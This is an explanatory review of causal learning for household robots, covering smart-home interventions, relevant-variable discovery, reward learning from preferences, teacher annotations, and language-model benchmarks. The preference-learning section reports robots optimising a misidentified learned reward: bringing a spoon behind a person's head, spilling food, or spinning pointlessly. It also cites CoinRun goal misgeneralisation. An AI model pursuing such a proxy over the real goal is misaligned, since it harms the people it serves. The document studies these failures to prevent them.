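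P(division and cause | what happened) ∝ P(division and cause) × P(what happened | division and cause)

The model assigns a higher probability to an effect just after a complete action than in the middle of one. Suppose a resident always switches on the kettle and then puts down her keys. If the model used only frequency, it would group the two movements into one action. But the kettle's light comes on between them, which is evidence that the first action ends there.

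Like the participants, the model used both clues, and simpler rules did not explain the results of the fourth experiment. This supports learning the divisions and the causes together instead of fixing the divisions first. But the comparison was mainly qualitative. The model describes what an ideal learner should conclude from the evidence. It does not show how people reach their conclusions, or that a robot could do the same from ordinary video.

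### Subgoals as selections

Robot demonstrations also contain subtasks that nobody has labelled. A recording of someone preparing breakfast may include opening a cupboard, filling a kettle and moving a pan. If a robot could find these subtasks, it could reuse them in a different order.

Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024), in *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, argue that a subgoal acts as a selection, because the recording contains only the combinations of situation and action that achieve it. For example, suppose drivers reach a crossroads from the west or the east and turn left or right at random, so knowing where a driver came from doesn't help predict the turn. If we keep only the drivers who end up going north, all those from the west turned left and all those from the east turned right. The selection has created a perfect association between the situation (where the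 driver came from) and the action (the turn).

In a causal graph, this is another case of two arrows that meet:

situation → subgoal reached ← action

Qiu and colleagues use the independence patterns described earlier to tell a subgoal from a common cause or an intermediate step. Knowing a common cause or an intermediate step would make the situation and the action independent, but knowing that a driver reached the subgoal leaves them dependent. The simplest version of this test assumes that the hidden variable plays one role throughout.

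Qiu and colleagues use "subgoal" to mean the result that the actions achieve, not the wish to achieve it. One could argue that wanting to go north comes before the turn and causes it, which would make the wish a common cause of many actions. Qiu and colleagues also point out that choosing a different subtask doesn't change how the world responds to an action. For example, a kettle boils the same way whether the water is for tea or soup.

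Their program looks for the smallest set of behaviour patterns that explains the demonstrations. If people act differently in the same situation, it assigns the actions to different subtasks, such as turning left and turning right at the crossroads. It finds the patterns with a form of matrix factorisation, which describes each recording as a combination of short sequences that recur at different times. In a simulated kitchen, the subtasks it found helped imitation-learning policies generalise to new tasks.

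### What a program could recover in principle

In *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) object that this factorisation is not guaranteed to find the true subtasks, and that it assumes people finish one task before starting another. Two of them also worked on the earlier method. Their paper proves what a program could recover from unlimited data, even if tasks overlap, stop and resume.

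The first result concerns which parts of a recording belong to the same task. Suppose a cup of tea ends up with one spoonful of sugar. If we know that the resident added it before the milk, we can infer that she did not add it afterwards. The finished tea links the two moments because both contributed to it. Zheng and colleagues prove that two segments both contribute to a task if and only if:

their states remain dependent, given the task and the states just before and after each

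Including the neighbouring states blocks any influence that passes from one moment to the next, so any remaining dependence must come through the task.

The second result concerns which features of the situation matter for a task. A general-purpose model may mix relevant features with irrelevant ones. If training also favours the fewest possible links between features and tasks, the relevant features it finds will depend only on the true relevant features:

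features found for the task = h(true features for the task)

The function h is reversible, so it loses no relevant information. But the guarantee covers the features as a group and doesn't ensure that they are separated from each other. In a test with generated pictures of cats, a model trained this way could add a hat or glasses without changing much else, while one trained without the preference for few links also changed features such as colour.

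The researchers tested the first result on sports videos by having the program identify which interactions between players were taking place in each frame. It achieved a mean average precision of 0.25, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.12 for the best alternative. That is a clear improvement but far from the exact recovery that the theorem guarantees with unlimited data.

The guarantees require no assumptions about the shape of the formulas, but they do require several others. The program must receive the tasks, or a pool of candidates that includes them, and each task must appear in at least two segments. The data must also satisfy faithfulness, which the shift worker's balanced timetable violates. Finally, each observation must determine the complete state of the scene. The microphone in her house doesn't meet this last condition, so the odds would still be 8 to 20 for a larger model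 given the same noon readings.

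## What can a robot learn about causes by acting?

By acting, a robot can learn which of two linked things causes the other and which features of a scene matter for a task. Researchers have tested this mostly in simulations, where a program can switch, move or break anything. A robot in a real home can control lamps and heaters but not the weather, and it shouldn't wake people up as an experiment.

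Suppose a lamp and a radio are each on half the time, and in 90 per cent of hours they are both on or both off. The lamp might control the radio through a smart plug, the radio might control the lamp, or a resident might use both whenever she is in the room. Under all three explanations, the radio is on in 90 per cent of the hours when the lamp is on, so the robot can't tell which is right by collecting more records of the two devices. The explanations differ in what happens when the robot itself switches on one of the devices.

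| Explanation | Chance the radio is on after the robot switches on the lamp | Chance the lamp is on after the robot switches on the radio |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp controls radio | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Radio controls lamp | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Resident uses both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the robot switches on the lamp ten times and finds the radio on nine times, the odds that the lamp controls the radio, compared with either alternative, grow about 40-fold:

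(0.9 / 0.5)⁹ × (0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 40

The robot has to choose at random when to switch on the lamp. If it did so only when it heard the resident come in, her arrival would be a confounder, and the trials would add nothing to the old records. People also learn more by acting. *Cause-effect perception in an object place task* (2026) cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2003) in which people identified causal structures better when they could intervene than when they only observed.

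### Switching devices in a smart home

In *To do or not to do*, Fadiga, Houzé and colleagues (2021) combined such tests with ordinary records. In their example, a resident moves a lamp close to the thermometer. On short winter days the lamp stays on longer and warms the thermometer, so the room turns unexpectedly cold. No manufacturer could have listed this link in advance, because it exists only in that home.

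Their program treats every variable as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the heater is on or the room is warm. It starts with arrows in both directions between every pair of variables and then removes arrows:

1. Take a device the program can set, such as the heater. Disconnect it from its sensors, switch it on in some trials and off in others, wait a fixed time, and record the other variables.
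2. For each of the other variables, use a chi-squared test to compare its values with the heater on and off. If there is no clear difference, remove the arrow from the heater to that variable.
3. Repeat the tests while holding one other variable fixed, then two, and so on. Suppose a resident's presence turns on the heater, which warms the room. With the heater held off, her presence no longer affects the temperature, so the program removes the direct arrow from presence to temperature.
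4. For a variable it can't set directly, such as room temperature, look for correlations in the ordinary records, as the PC algorithm does. Remove the arrow if there is no correlation, and otherwise keep it as a candidate.
5. Remove any loops. The program prefers a direction it has tested to one that rests on correlation, and drops a candidate if a common cause already explains it. If several candidates form a loop, it drops the weakest.

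The chi-squared test measures whether a difference is larger than chance would usually produce. For example, suppose the room is warm in 9 of 10 trials with the heater on and in 3 of 10 with it off. The 20 trials then contain 12 warm results and 8 cold ones:

χ² = 20 × (9 × 7 − 1 × 3)² / (10 × 10 × 12 × 8) = 7.5

This is above 3.84, the usual threshold for a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, so the program keeps the arrow from heater to temperature. If a lamp raised the share of trials with high power use from 4 in 10 to just 6 in 10, the result would be 0.8, and the program would remove a real arrow. With the same proportions, the program would need 48 trials at each setting to keep that arrow.

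Fadiga and colleagues tested the program in a simulated home with four rooms, using about 500 observations and 20 interventions per variable at each stage. In the living room, they didn't let it set the presence sensor, the power consumption or the room temperature. The program missed one true arrow, from the lamp to power consumption, because the lamp uses far less power than the heater. It also added one false arrow based only on correlation.

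They then varied which variables the program could set. When it could set all of them, its graph was close to the true one. When it could set fewer, it made mistakes in the links between variables it couldn't set, but the other links stayed mostly correct. Fadiga and colleagues reported these results as graphs, not error rates, so the results don't show how quickly accuracy falls as the program can set fewer variables. In a bathroom where the lamp was close to the thermometer, the program found the extra arrow. When that thermometer read hot with the heater off, the resulting model gave a 61 per cent probability that the lamp was on.

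This would be harder in a real home, where a robot couldn't set some of the variables that the program could set in the living-room test, such as the resident's location and the outdoor temperature. The researchers also chose the waiting time by hand, but a lamp might take much longer to warm a thermometer than to light a room. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of variables, so they suggest starting from a general model of a home and testing only the links to newly added devices.

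### Finding what a movement depends on

A robot arm stacking blocks doesn't need a graph of everything on the table. It needs to know which features its movement has to take into account. Lee, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reasoning in Simulation for Structure and Transfer Learning*, described each block with seven numbers: two for its position, one for its rotation, one for its height and three for its colour. Ten blocks give 70 numbers, most of which don't matter when the task is to put one particular block on another. Their method, CREST, uses a rough simulator to find the ones that do:

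1. Generate a scene at random and search for a movement that succeeds in it.
2. Change one variable, such as the colour of one block, and repeat the same movement.
3. If the movement now fails, mark the variable as relevant. If it still succeeds, leave the variable out.
4. For each relevant variable, find a movement that works in the changed scene and differs from the original in as few settings as possible. The height of the bottom block, for example, might affect how far the arm descends but not how far it moves sideways.

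The final policy receives only the relevant variables, so repainting a spare block cannot affect it. A rough simulator is often good enough to identify these variables, because a robot can learn that an object's weight affects how hard to push it without an exact model of friction. The rough simulator also produced trials 400 times as fast as a detailed one for stacking blocks and 65 times as fast for opening a crate.

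On artificial problems that met the method's assumptions, CREST found all the relevant variables in every trial. When the researchers added noise to the actions, CREST also marked some irrelevant variables as relevant. This gives the policy unnecessary inputs, which is safer than leaving out necessary ones.

Lee and colleagues then trained policies in the rough simulator and moved them to the detailed one. Policies that received only the relevant variables needed less further training than those that received all variables, and worked better under changed conditions and in larger scenes. The researchers also tested block stacking on a real robot arm, where the policies with only the relevant variables did better without further training. They tested the crate task only in simulation.

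The simulator has to include every variable that will change in real use. CREST also changes one variable at a time, so what it finds can depend on the starting scene. In the vacuum cleaner example, fitting or removing a silencer makes no difference if the owner is out at the start. If she is asleep at the start and the silencer is fitted, removing it wakes her.

The doctoral thesis *Causal Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Lee, 2024) presents an extension called SCALE that repeats the search from many starting scenes. It segments the scenes by cause, grouping those with the same relevant variables, and trains a separate skill for each group. In one block-stacking experiment, another block stood in the way, and its height mattered only if it was taller than the target block. SCALE found one skill for a clear path and another for an obstructed one, and learned when to use each.

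### Learning what to ignore from trial runs

CREST needs a simulator with settings it can change one by one. In *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues instead present Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM), which uses the robot's own trial runs to learn which variables affect the reward and which affect each variable's next value. CBM keeps the variables that affect the reward, directly or through other variables, and discards the rest. Because the links between variables describe the environment, the robot can reuse them for other tasks there.

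To decide whether a variable affects the reward, CBM compares predictions with and without it. It keeps the arrow if the average gain exceeds a threshold:

average of log [P(reward given all variables) / P(reward given all but this one)]

If including the variable raises the probability of the actual reward from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain is log(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59. If including it doesn't change the probability, the gain is 0.

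An earlier method, Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), kept every variable that the robot could change and any that altered the effects of its actions. It would therefore keep blocks that the task didn't involve, and a car using it would ignore traffic lights because the car can't change them. A home robot can't change the shift worker's timetable either, but the timetable determines when vacuuming does harm.

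In simulated tasks, Wang and colleagues added 40 irrelevant variables, half of which changed with the robot's own actions. After training, they replaced the values of all task-irrelevant variables with random noise. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

| Variables the policy received | Picking, normal | Picking, with noise | Stacking, normal | Stacking, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
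| The correct ones, supplied by the researchers | 94 | 94 | 98 | 98 |
| Those chosen by CBM | 94 | 94 | 74 | 74 |
| Those chosen by CDL | 91 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| All | 86 | 0 | 31 | 0 |

Small errors in the graph can have large consequences, because one false arrow can make the program keep a variable it doesn't need, along with everything that influences that variable. In the block environment, a better kind of prediction model raised the share of correct arrows only from 87.5 to 90.5 per cent, but it raised the share of variables that the program correctly kept or discarded for the picking task from 53.2 to 95.7 per cent.

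The robot acts during these trials, but it doesn't set each variable separately. CBM infers most arrows from predictions, so an unrecorded common cause could still mislead it. It also receives a ready-made list of variables instead of camera images, and all the tests were simulated. Training took up to 30,000 episodes for picking and 60,000 for stacking, which is far too many for a task where failing wakes somebody.

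### Blocking one part of a chain

Some systems need far fewer trials. In the earlier example, a doorbell makes a dog bark, and the barking makes a sleeper stir. If someone silences the bell, the dog doesn't bark and the sleeper doesn't stir. If someone keeps the dog quiet, the bell still rings but the sleeper doesn't stir. These two tests reveal the whole chain without information about timing.

In *Causal Discovery in Action*, Panayiotou and Şimşek (2026) proved that blocking objects one at a time reveals the direct causes in any chain reaction where each object has only one direct trigger and blocking an object stops everything after it. Their program holds one object still, runs the machine and records which other objects move. If an object never moves while another is blocked, the program counts it as downstream of the blocked one. The program then keeps only the direct links, so if the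 bell sets off the dog and the dog wakes the sleeper, it doesn't draw an arrow from the bell to the sleeper.

An object that isn't downstream might also fail to move by chance in every run. If such an object moves with a probability of at least q, the chance of this mistake after n runs is at most e^(−qn). To get every link in a machine of N objects right with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to block each object n times, where:

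n ≥ [ln(N(N − 1)) + ln(1/δ)] / q

For their four-object chain, q was about 0.42 at the largest random shifts in starting position, so by the formula, 95 per cent reliability requires 13 runs per object. With the same q, a machine of 24 objects would need only 22 runs per object.

In practice, the program needed far fewer. Panayiotou and Şimşek simulated six machines with 4 to 24 objects and repeated each test with 100 random seeds. At the largest shifts, blocking each object once or twice recovered the exact graph at least 95 per cent of the time. Blocking each object twice in the 24-object machine still took 48 runs. With smaller shifts, the four-object chain needed three or four blockings per object.

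Two programs that only watched did much worse, although the researchers gave them perfect information about collisions and timing. The better one reached F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.83, compared with 0.96 or above for blocking. For example, watching failed when two buttons went down together and released different objects.

The experiments used machines in a physics simulator and no robot, and the program always knew correctly which objects had moved. Many household effects also have more than one direct cause. The vacuum cleaner wakes the resident only if it makes noise and she is asleep, and she might also wake on her own. Panayiotou and Şimşek acknowledge that effects needing several triggers would require blocking combinations of objects, which takes far more experiments.

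### Starting from images

A robot's camera supplies only pixels, so the robot has to work out from them which objects moved. In *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate variables such as the tilt of a domino from an image. They then set each variable to known values in turn and use the results to correct the network's estimates. If it estimates a 20-degree tilt as 17 degrees, for example, the correction brings the estimate closer to 20. A search like the PC algorithm's then finds which variables are linked, and further interventions show which variable in each linked pair is the cause.

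In a comparison using simulated dominoes, intervening helped the program more than collecting the same number of extra observations. The program recovered the true graph with 1,800 or 3,600 additional records from interventions, but with as many additional observations it left six links without a direction. The researchers repeated the comparison with three random seeds. Choosing each intervention to resolve the most uncertain links did not reduce the number of records needed, compared with intervening on the variables in turn.

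Results on the full set of tasks were less consistent. The program found the exact graph for a physical simulation of dominoes and for a pick-and-place task, but made four to nine errors on each of the other six tasks. One of those six tasks used *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark in which a simulated robot makes shapes from blocks. A user can change every causal variable in it, including masses, colours and sizes.

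Reading the images more accurately didn't always improve predictions. One network that the researchers retrained in the ordinary way had a lower average reading error than the corrected network (11.4 against 12.9 on their scale), but its error in predicting the effects of familiar interventions was about twice as large.

People tell the program which variables exist and supply labelled examples, although the paper's title suggests that it learns from pixels alone. The program also assumes that no common cause is missing. All the scenes were simulated. Ding and colleagues keep their training code, data and trained models private, so other researchers can't yet rerun the tests.

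### When the experiment would be on a person

Baldo and colleagues point out that most causal work in robotics has dealt with manipulation. Around people, they write, the question becomes whether the robot influences them at all. A robot can knock over a block a thousand times to find out what makes it fall, but it shouldn't keep waking people to learn that noise wakes them.

Even a small experiment would be unpleasant for the resident. Suppose the robot picks eight of her naps and vacuums during four of them, chosen at random. She wakes early from those four and sleeps through the others. If vacuuming had no effect and she would have woken early from four of the eight anyway, the chance that the robot picked exactly those four would be 1 in 70. This is fairly convincing evidence, but the experiment cuts short four of her naps and tests only one cleaner in one room. She might also start wearing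 earplugs or unplug the robot, which would change what later trials measure.

The robot can safely test the first part of the causal chain. While the house is empty, it can vacuum each room with the bedroom door open and closed, and measure the noise with a microphone by the bed. This shows whether cleaning the kitchen is audible in the bedroom and how much a silencer helps, but not how much noise wakes the resident. The robot can't find that level by playing only very quiet sounds while she sleeps, because she might ignore those and wake at a slightly louder one, so it would eventually have to wake her.

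The robot can also learn from noises it doesn't make, by recording whether the resident stirs when a neighbour drills or a courier rings the bell. Panayiotou and Şimşek note that in a chain reaction, natural failures can replace deliberate blocking, provided that every part sometimes fails. If one part never fails, even unlimited observation may not reveal the causal graph. Similarly, if a bedroom is always quiet at night, the robot can't learn from its records how noise affects a sleeper.

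A robot that relies on chance events also can't control when they happen. If a rubbish lorry passes at 06:55 and the resident's alarm rings at 07:00, she will often be awake shortly after the lorry passes, even if it never wakes her. The robot would have to compare these mornings with others on which the alarm was set but no lorry came.

Failures are harmless in simulation. *Cause-effect perception in an object place task* describes a virtual-reality experiment in which people were asked to put down glasses as quickly as possible without breaking them. A handheld device reproduced each glass's weight and its contact with the surface. After the last session, about 76 per cent of participants correctly identified a link between weight and how easily a glass broke, and about 43 per cent identified a link between colour and breaking. Participants could not reliably tell whether weight or colour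 was the cause.

The researchers had invented the rule that colour affects how easily a glass breaks, so a robot that learned it in this simulation could handle real glasses wrongly. A simulated resident likewise wakes at whatever noise level the programmer has chosen. A robot can't discover from such a simulation that the real resident sleeps through the vacuuming but wakes at the beep when the cleaner finishes.

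Fadiga and colleagues suggest running interventions on a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the system. This would spare the residents many tests, but the twin would need to include the beep's effect on her. The robot could learn that effect only from a past event, a new experiment or a person telling it.

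## Can people or language models tell the robot the cause?

People can give a robot causal knowledge that its records lack, but their complaints and ratings rarely contain it. People help more when they point out what matters while demonstrating a task. Language models can supply general facts, such as that noise wakes people. But in a 2026 test on videos of everyday work, even the best models often misjudged what an action required or what it would change.

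### What "not now" leaves open

Suppose the vacuum cleaner wakes the shift worker at noon on day 21 and she tells the robot, "Not now." Like the person who complains in Pearl and Mackenzie's vacuuming story, she doesn't say why. She might object to any cleaning at noon, to the sound of the vacuum cleaner, to being woken, or to a robot moving around while she sleeps. The table shows whether each objection would also apply in three other situations.

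| Reason for "not now" | Vacuuming at 18:00 while she is awake | Vacuuming at 10:00 while she is asleep | Silent mopping at noon while she is asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hour | no | no | yes |
| The noise | yes | yes | no |
| Being woken | no | yes | no |
| The robot's presence | no | yes | yes |

Seven more complaints about vacuuming at noon while she sleeps would fit all four reasons equally well, but two questions can show which one is right. The robot first asks whether silent mopping at noon would be all right. If she says no, the reason is the hour or the robot's presence, and asking about vacuuming at 10:00 shows which. If she says yes, the reason is the noise or being woken, and asking about vacuuming at 18:00 shows which. This works only if the true reason is on the robot's list.

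A rating contains even less information than a complaint. In preference-based reward learning, a person sees two recordings of a robot and picks the better one. A program then fits a reward function r, which gives each recording a score, so that the preferred recordings tend to score higher:

P(person prefers B to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If B scores 2 points more than A, the predicted probability that the person prefers B is 0.88. The robot then learns a policy that earns the highest score it can. Any feature that usually differs between good and bad recordings can produce the right scores, even if the person didn't care about it.

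### The spoon behind the head

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this method in three simulated tasks. A robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. The researchers generated 52,326 comparisons for each task from a known true score instead of asking people, so they could check what the learned reward had missed.

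| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly (%) | Success after training on the learned reward (%) | Success after training on the true score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon in front of the person's face. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. In front of the face, rewards of −d and −|d| are identical, and both increase as the spoon approaches the mouth. But 10 centimetres behind the mouth, −|d| is −10 and −d is +10. The learned reward behaved like −d, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

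The fault was in the learned reward, not the policy. The learned reward gave the resulting behaviour an average of 277 points, compared with 124 for the policy that fed the person properly. Their true scores were −27 and 129, respectively.

Leaving out irrelevant features helped in the reaching task, where the robot had learned to fold its arm and spin because fast movement had occurred slightly more often with good scores. It didn't help in the feeding task, because the spoon's position is relevant and the program had only learned the wrong formula for it.

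Errors in the comparisons also made the resulting policies much worse, though accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. Some reward functions that were 99.5 per cent accurate led to worse behaviour than others that were 98.5 per cent accurate. A developer who checked only how well each reward function predicted people's choices would therefore have picked a worse one.

Sometimes the program couldn't observe the reason for a preference. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward function, success in feeding fell from 97 to 4 per cent, because the robot spilled the food and then brought the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true score succeeded in 99 per cent of trials without seeing the food, so the robot had enough information to do the task. The program failed because it had to learn the goal from comparisons that depended on food it couldn't see.

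In the scratching task, more comparisons and a larger network didn't solve the problem. Performance improved greatly once the researchers added a variable that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch. A person who can name the relevant event may help more than one who supplies thousands more ratings. But a formula generated all the comparisons, so the experiments don't show how often real people's ratings cause such errors.

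*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this failure "reward confusion" and relates it to the video game CoinRun, where programs trained with the coin always on the right can learn to run right instead of going for the coin. The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout training, so even a perfect account of what a person wants doesn't guarantee that the policy will pursue that goal.

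### Marking the cup

If the robot can't infer the reason from what people choose or do, a teacher can point out what matters. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands next to the cup. The robot may learn to reach beside the bowl, and then fail when someone moves the bowl.

Suppose the cup always stands 20 centimetres to the right of the bowl. Let c and b be their positions along the counter. For any weight w, this rule sends the arm to the cup in every demonstration:

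target = w × c + (1 − w) × (b + 20)

If the cup is at 50 and the bowl moves from 30 to 60, the rule with w = 0.5 sends the arm to 65, which is 15 centimetres from the cup. More demonstrations with the same arrangement would not determine w.

CIVIL gets the missing information from the teacher in two ways. Before the demonstration, the teacher sticks small cubes with printed patterns on the relevant objects, and a camera tracks their positions. During the demonstration, the teacher also says what matters, for example "pick up the coffee cup". Training then works as follows:

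1. An existing vision program finds the objects that the teacher marked or mentioned. CIVIL blacks out the rest of each image and paints over the markers.
2. One network turns the blacked-out images into a short list of numbers. Some of these must match the marker positions, and the rest can represent anything else that helps predict the teacher's movements. A second network learns to choose the movements from these numbers.
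3. CIVIL freezes the first network and trains another to produce the same numbers from the full images. The robot can then work without markers or spoken instructions.

In the second step, CIVIL minimises the error in predicted movements plus the error in marker positions. In the third, it minimises the squared difference between the two lists of numbers:

‖f(blacked-out image) − c(full image)‖²

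Here f is the frozen network and c is its replacement. The teacher can also record extra scenes with the objects in new places, without demonstrating the task again.

### How much the markers helped

Dai and colleagues first compared CIVIL with five other methods in simulation. These were plain behavioural cloning, a network that learned general image features without human labels, a pretrained vision-language network, and two methods that focus on particular objects in the image. In one task, the robot had to pick up a red block that had stood only on the left or right of the table during the demonstrations. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL nearly always picked up the block from the middle of the table, while every other method succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. But CIVIL had also received extra images of the block in random places, along with its exact position in each, which probably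 explains part of the difference.

In another simulated task, a light signalled whether the robot should open a drawer or move a sliding door. CIVIL learned the task from 40 demonstrations and did better than the four methods that used special image features. Plain behavioural cloning also did well, so the extra human input mattered less in this task.

The researchers then tested four tasks on a real robot arm, each with a misleading object in the demonstrations. For example, a bowl always stood in front of the cup that the robot had to pick up, and a yellow cup always stood behind the button it had to press. For the tests, the researchers moved the misleading objects. CIVIL succeeded more often than two alternatives in all four tasks. One alternative focused on objects that the teacher had selected. It succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time, partly because its vision program lost track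 of objects when the gripper touched them. Its low success rate is therefore weak evidence about the value of knowing which object matters.

To test whether ordinary users could provide this information, Dai and colleagues asked ten students to teach the robot to place a cup under a coffee machine. Each student spent five minutes giving only demonstrations and five minutes giving demonstrations with markers and spoken explanations. They completed about 11 demonstrations without markers and 9 with them, because the markers took time to attach. The researchers then trained each method on about seven minutes of the pooled data and tested it three times in each of nine arrangements.

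| | Demonstrations only | With markers and speech (CIVIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations used in training | 15 | 13 |
| Task completed | about 40% | over 77% |
| Failed to pick up the cup | 48% | 15% |

The students also found the markers and speech intuitive, although eight of the ten had interacted with robots before. The results are good evidence that a few explanations can help more than a few extra demonstrations. They are weaker evidence that the explanations prevented causal confusion, because the cup always started in the same place. A robot that failed to pick it up may have been imprecise rather than misled by another object.

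CIVIL also needs a teacher who knows what matters and can point to it. Blacking out the rest of the image removes anything the teacher forgets to mention. A marker shows which object matters, but not how it should affect what the robot does. If someone marked a sleeping resident, the robot would still need examples to learn that her sleep is a reason not to vacuum.

### Background knowledge from language models

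People would rather not explain to each new robot that people sleep and that noise wakes them. Language models have already learned such facts, which appear often in the text they were trained on. In Wang and Srivastava's test, for example, the home robot's model could predict where a resident's belongings would go once the researchers had told it that he was ill.

In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues tested this kind of knowledge with pairs of variables such as altitude and temperature. Given only the variables' names, GPT-4 correctly identified which one affects the other in 97 per cent of the pairs, 13 percentage points more than the best earlier method. The models had memorised parts of this widely published test, which may have raised their scores.

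In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues objected that such answers don't show that a model can work out causes. People have written that altitude affects temperature, so a model can learn which words follow the question, much as another program learns that quiet follows a resident's departure. The model can then answer correctly only because somebody else found the cause.

A repeated fact can still be useful to a household robot. The day-shift records from the shift worker's house can't separate the clock rule from the presence rule, but a language model could set the starting odds. It might give the presence rule higher odds because noise matters to people, whatever the time. If it gave the clock rule higher odds instead, the robot couldn't use those records to correct them.

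The objection matters more for facts specific to one home, such as the lamp warming the thermometer. A language model can suggest that such a link is possible, but its training text contains no record of whether the link exists in this home.

### Causes in a video

A robot also has to connect general knowledge to what its camera shows. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026) test this with Causal-Plan-Bench, a set of 1,200 questions about first-person videos and images of people working in kitchens, factories and other places. In one question, a person takes the lid off a container and then washes the container. A good answer explains that removing the lid lets the sponge and water reach the inside.

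The questions cover 12 tasks in four groups:

- **Executability:** whether objects are in the right position for an action, whether they have the right properties, and whether the action is possible overall.
- **Effects:** how a person is acting on an object, where things will be afterwards, and what state they will be in.
- **Composition:** what is changing at a given moment, why a step is necessary, and how it makes the next step possible.
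- **Robustness:** how to repair a faulty plan, what would happen if a condition were missing, and how to recover from a failure.

Models choose from four options in the first two groups and write their own answers in the others. GPT-5.6 Sol marks the written answers against a reference answer. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Group | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Causal Planner | Project experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
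| Executability | 40.7 | 46.3 | 48.0 | 87.3 |
| Effects | 36.0 | 39.7 | 45.3 | 84.3 |
| Composition | 37.1 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 89.7 |
| Robustness | 38.9 | 44.2 | 45.2 | 86.5 |
| Overall | 38.2 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 87.0 |

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the existing models. Like most of the others, it was better at judging whether an action was possible than at judging its effects. It scored lowest, at 35 per cent, on identifying how a person was acting on an object in a single image, a task where guessing would score 25 per cent.

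Lu and colleagues had experts mark a sample of the written answers that GPT-5.6 Sol had marked. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 3 points more than the experts. It was too lenient on three recurring faults: some repaired plans left out a physical condition that the next step needed, some recovery plans included no check that the fix had worked, and other answers gave the right actions but not the change that connected them.

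The gap of more than 40 points between GPT-6 Astra and the experts doesn't measure causal reasoning alone. The experts belonged to the team that had developed the tasks, so they knew what a good answer should contain. Models could also fail by misreading the video. Without visual information, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score fell from 37.0 to 20.1, and models did about as well on the multiple-choice questions as they would have by guessing. So general knowledge wasn't enough to answer most of those questions, but this doesn't show whether models that had the video went wrong in seeing the scene or in reasoning about it.

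Lu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Causal Planner, on a million similar examples from videos that the benchmark didn't use. The training raised its score by 12 points on their benchmark but by only 3.5 to 4.9 points on three outside tests, and GPT-6 Astra beat it on all three. Some of the 12-point gain may therefore come from learning the format of the benchmark's questions. No robot carried out any of the plans, so the study doesn't show whether a higher score leads to fewer mistakes in a home.

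### When the cause is known but people's interests conflict

A robot can have a correct causal graph and still not know which outcome to prefer. Suppose a glass breaks in the hall while the shift worker sleeps and her child is at home. The robot may know that vacuuming will wake her and that leaving the glass could injure the child, but it still has to decide how much each outcome matters. Checking whether she is asleep can also create a conflict, because a camera in her bedroom would invade her privacy.

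*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents a benchmark of 8,707 such household conflicts. Each has a computer-generated image, a description of the situation and several possible actions. In one, the hallway floor is wet and a woman is crying against the wall. The robot could dry the floor so that nobody slips, or comfort her first. Language models wrote the situations and labelled the value that each action served, such as safety, privacy or efficiency. Other programs and people then checked the results.

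The researchers tested ten vision-language models used in robotics research. When the models could choose freely, they tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy and the protection of sensitive information. The researchers then asked them to put one value first. The models picked a suitable action 65 to 80 per cent of the time when that value matched their usual choice, but only 13 to 25 per cent of the time when it conflicted. In the conflicting cases, six of the ten models did worse than random picking, which would have been right about 20 per cent of the time.

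Some models didn't identify which action served the requested value. Even when they had identified the value correctly in a separate question, they chose a suitable action only 16 to 29 per cent of the time. A robot could therefore identify closing a door as a way to protect somebody's privacy and still leave it open after a resident had told it to put privacy first.

All ten models were fairly small, so larger ones may follow such instructions better. After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on part of the benchmark, its accuracy in conflicting cases rose from 18 to 78 per cent on situations it had not seen. But each instruction named only one value to put first. If the shift worker asks for quiet and her child asks for a clean floor, the robot also needs a way to decide whose request comes first.
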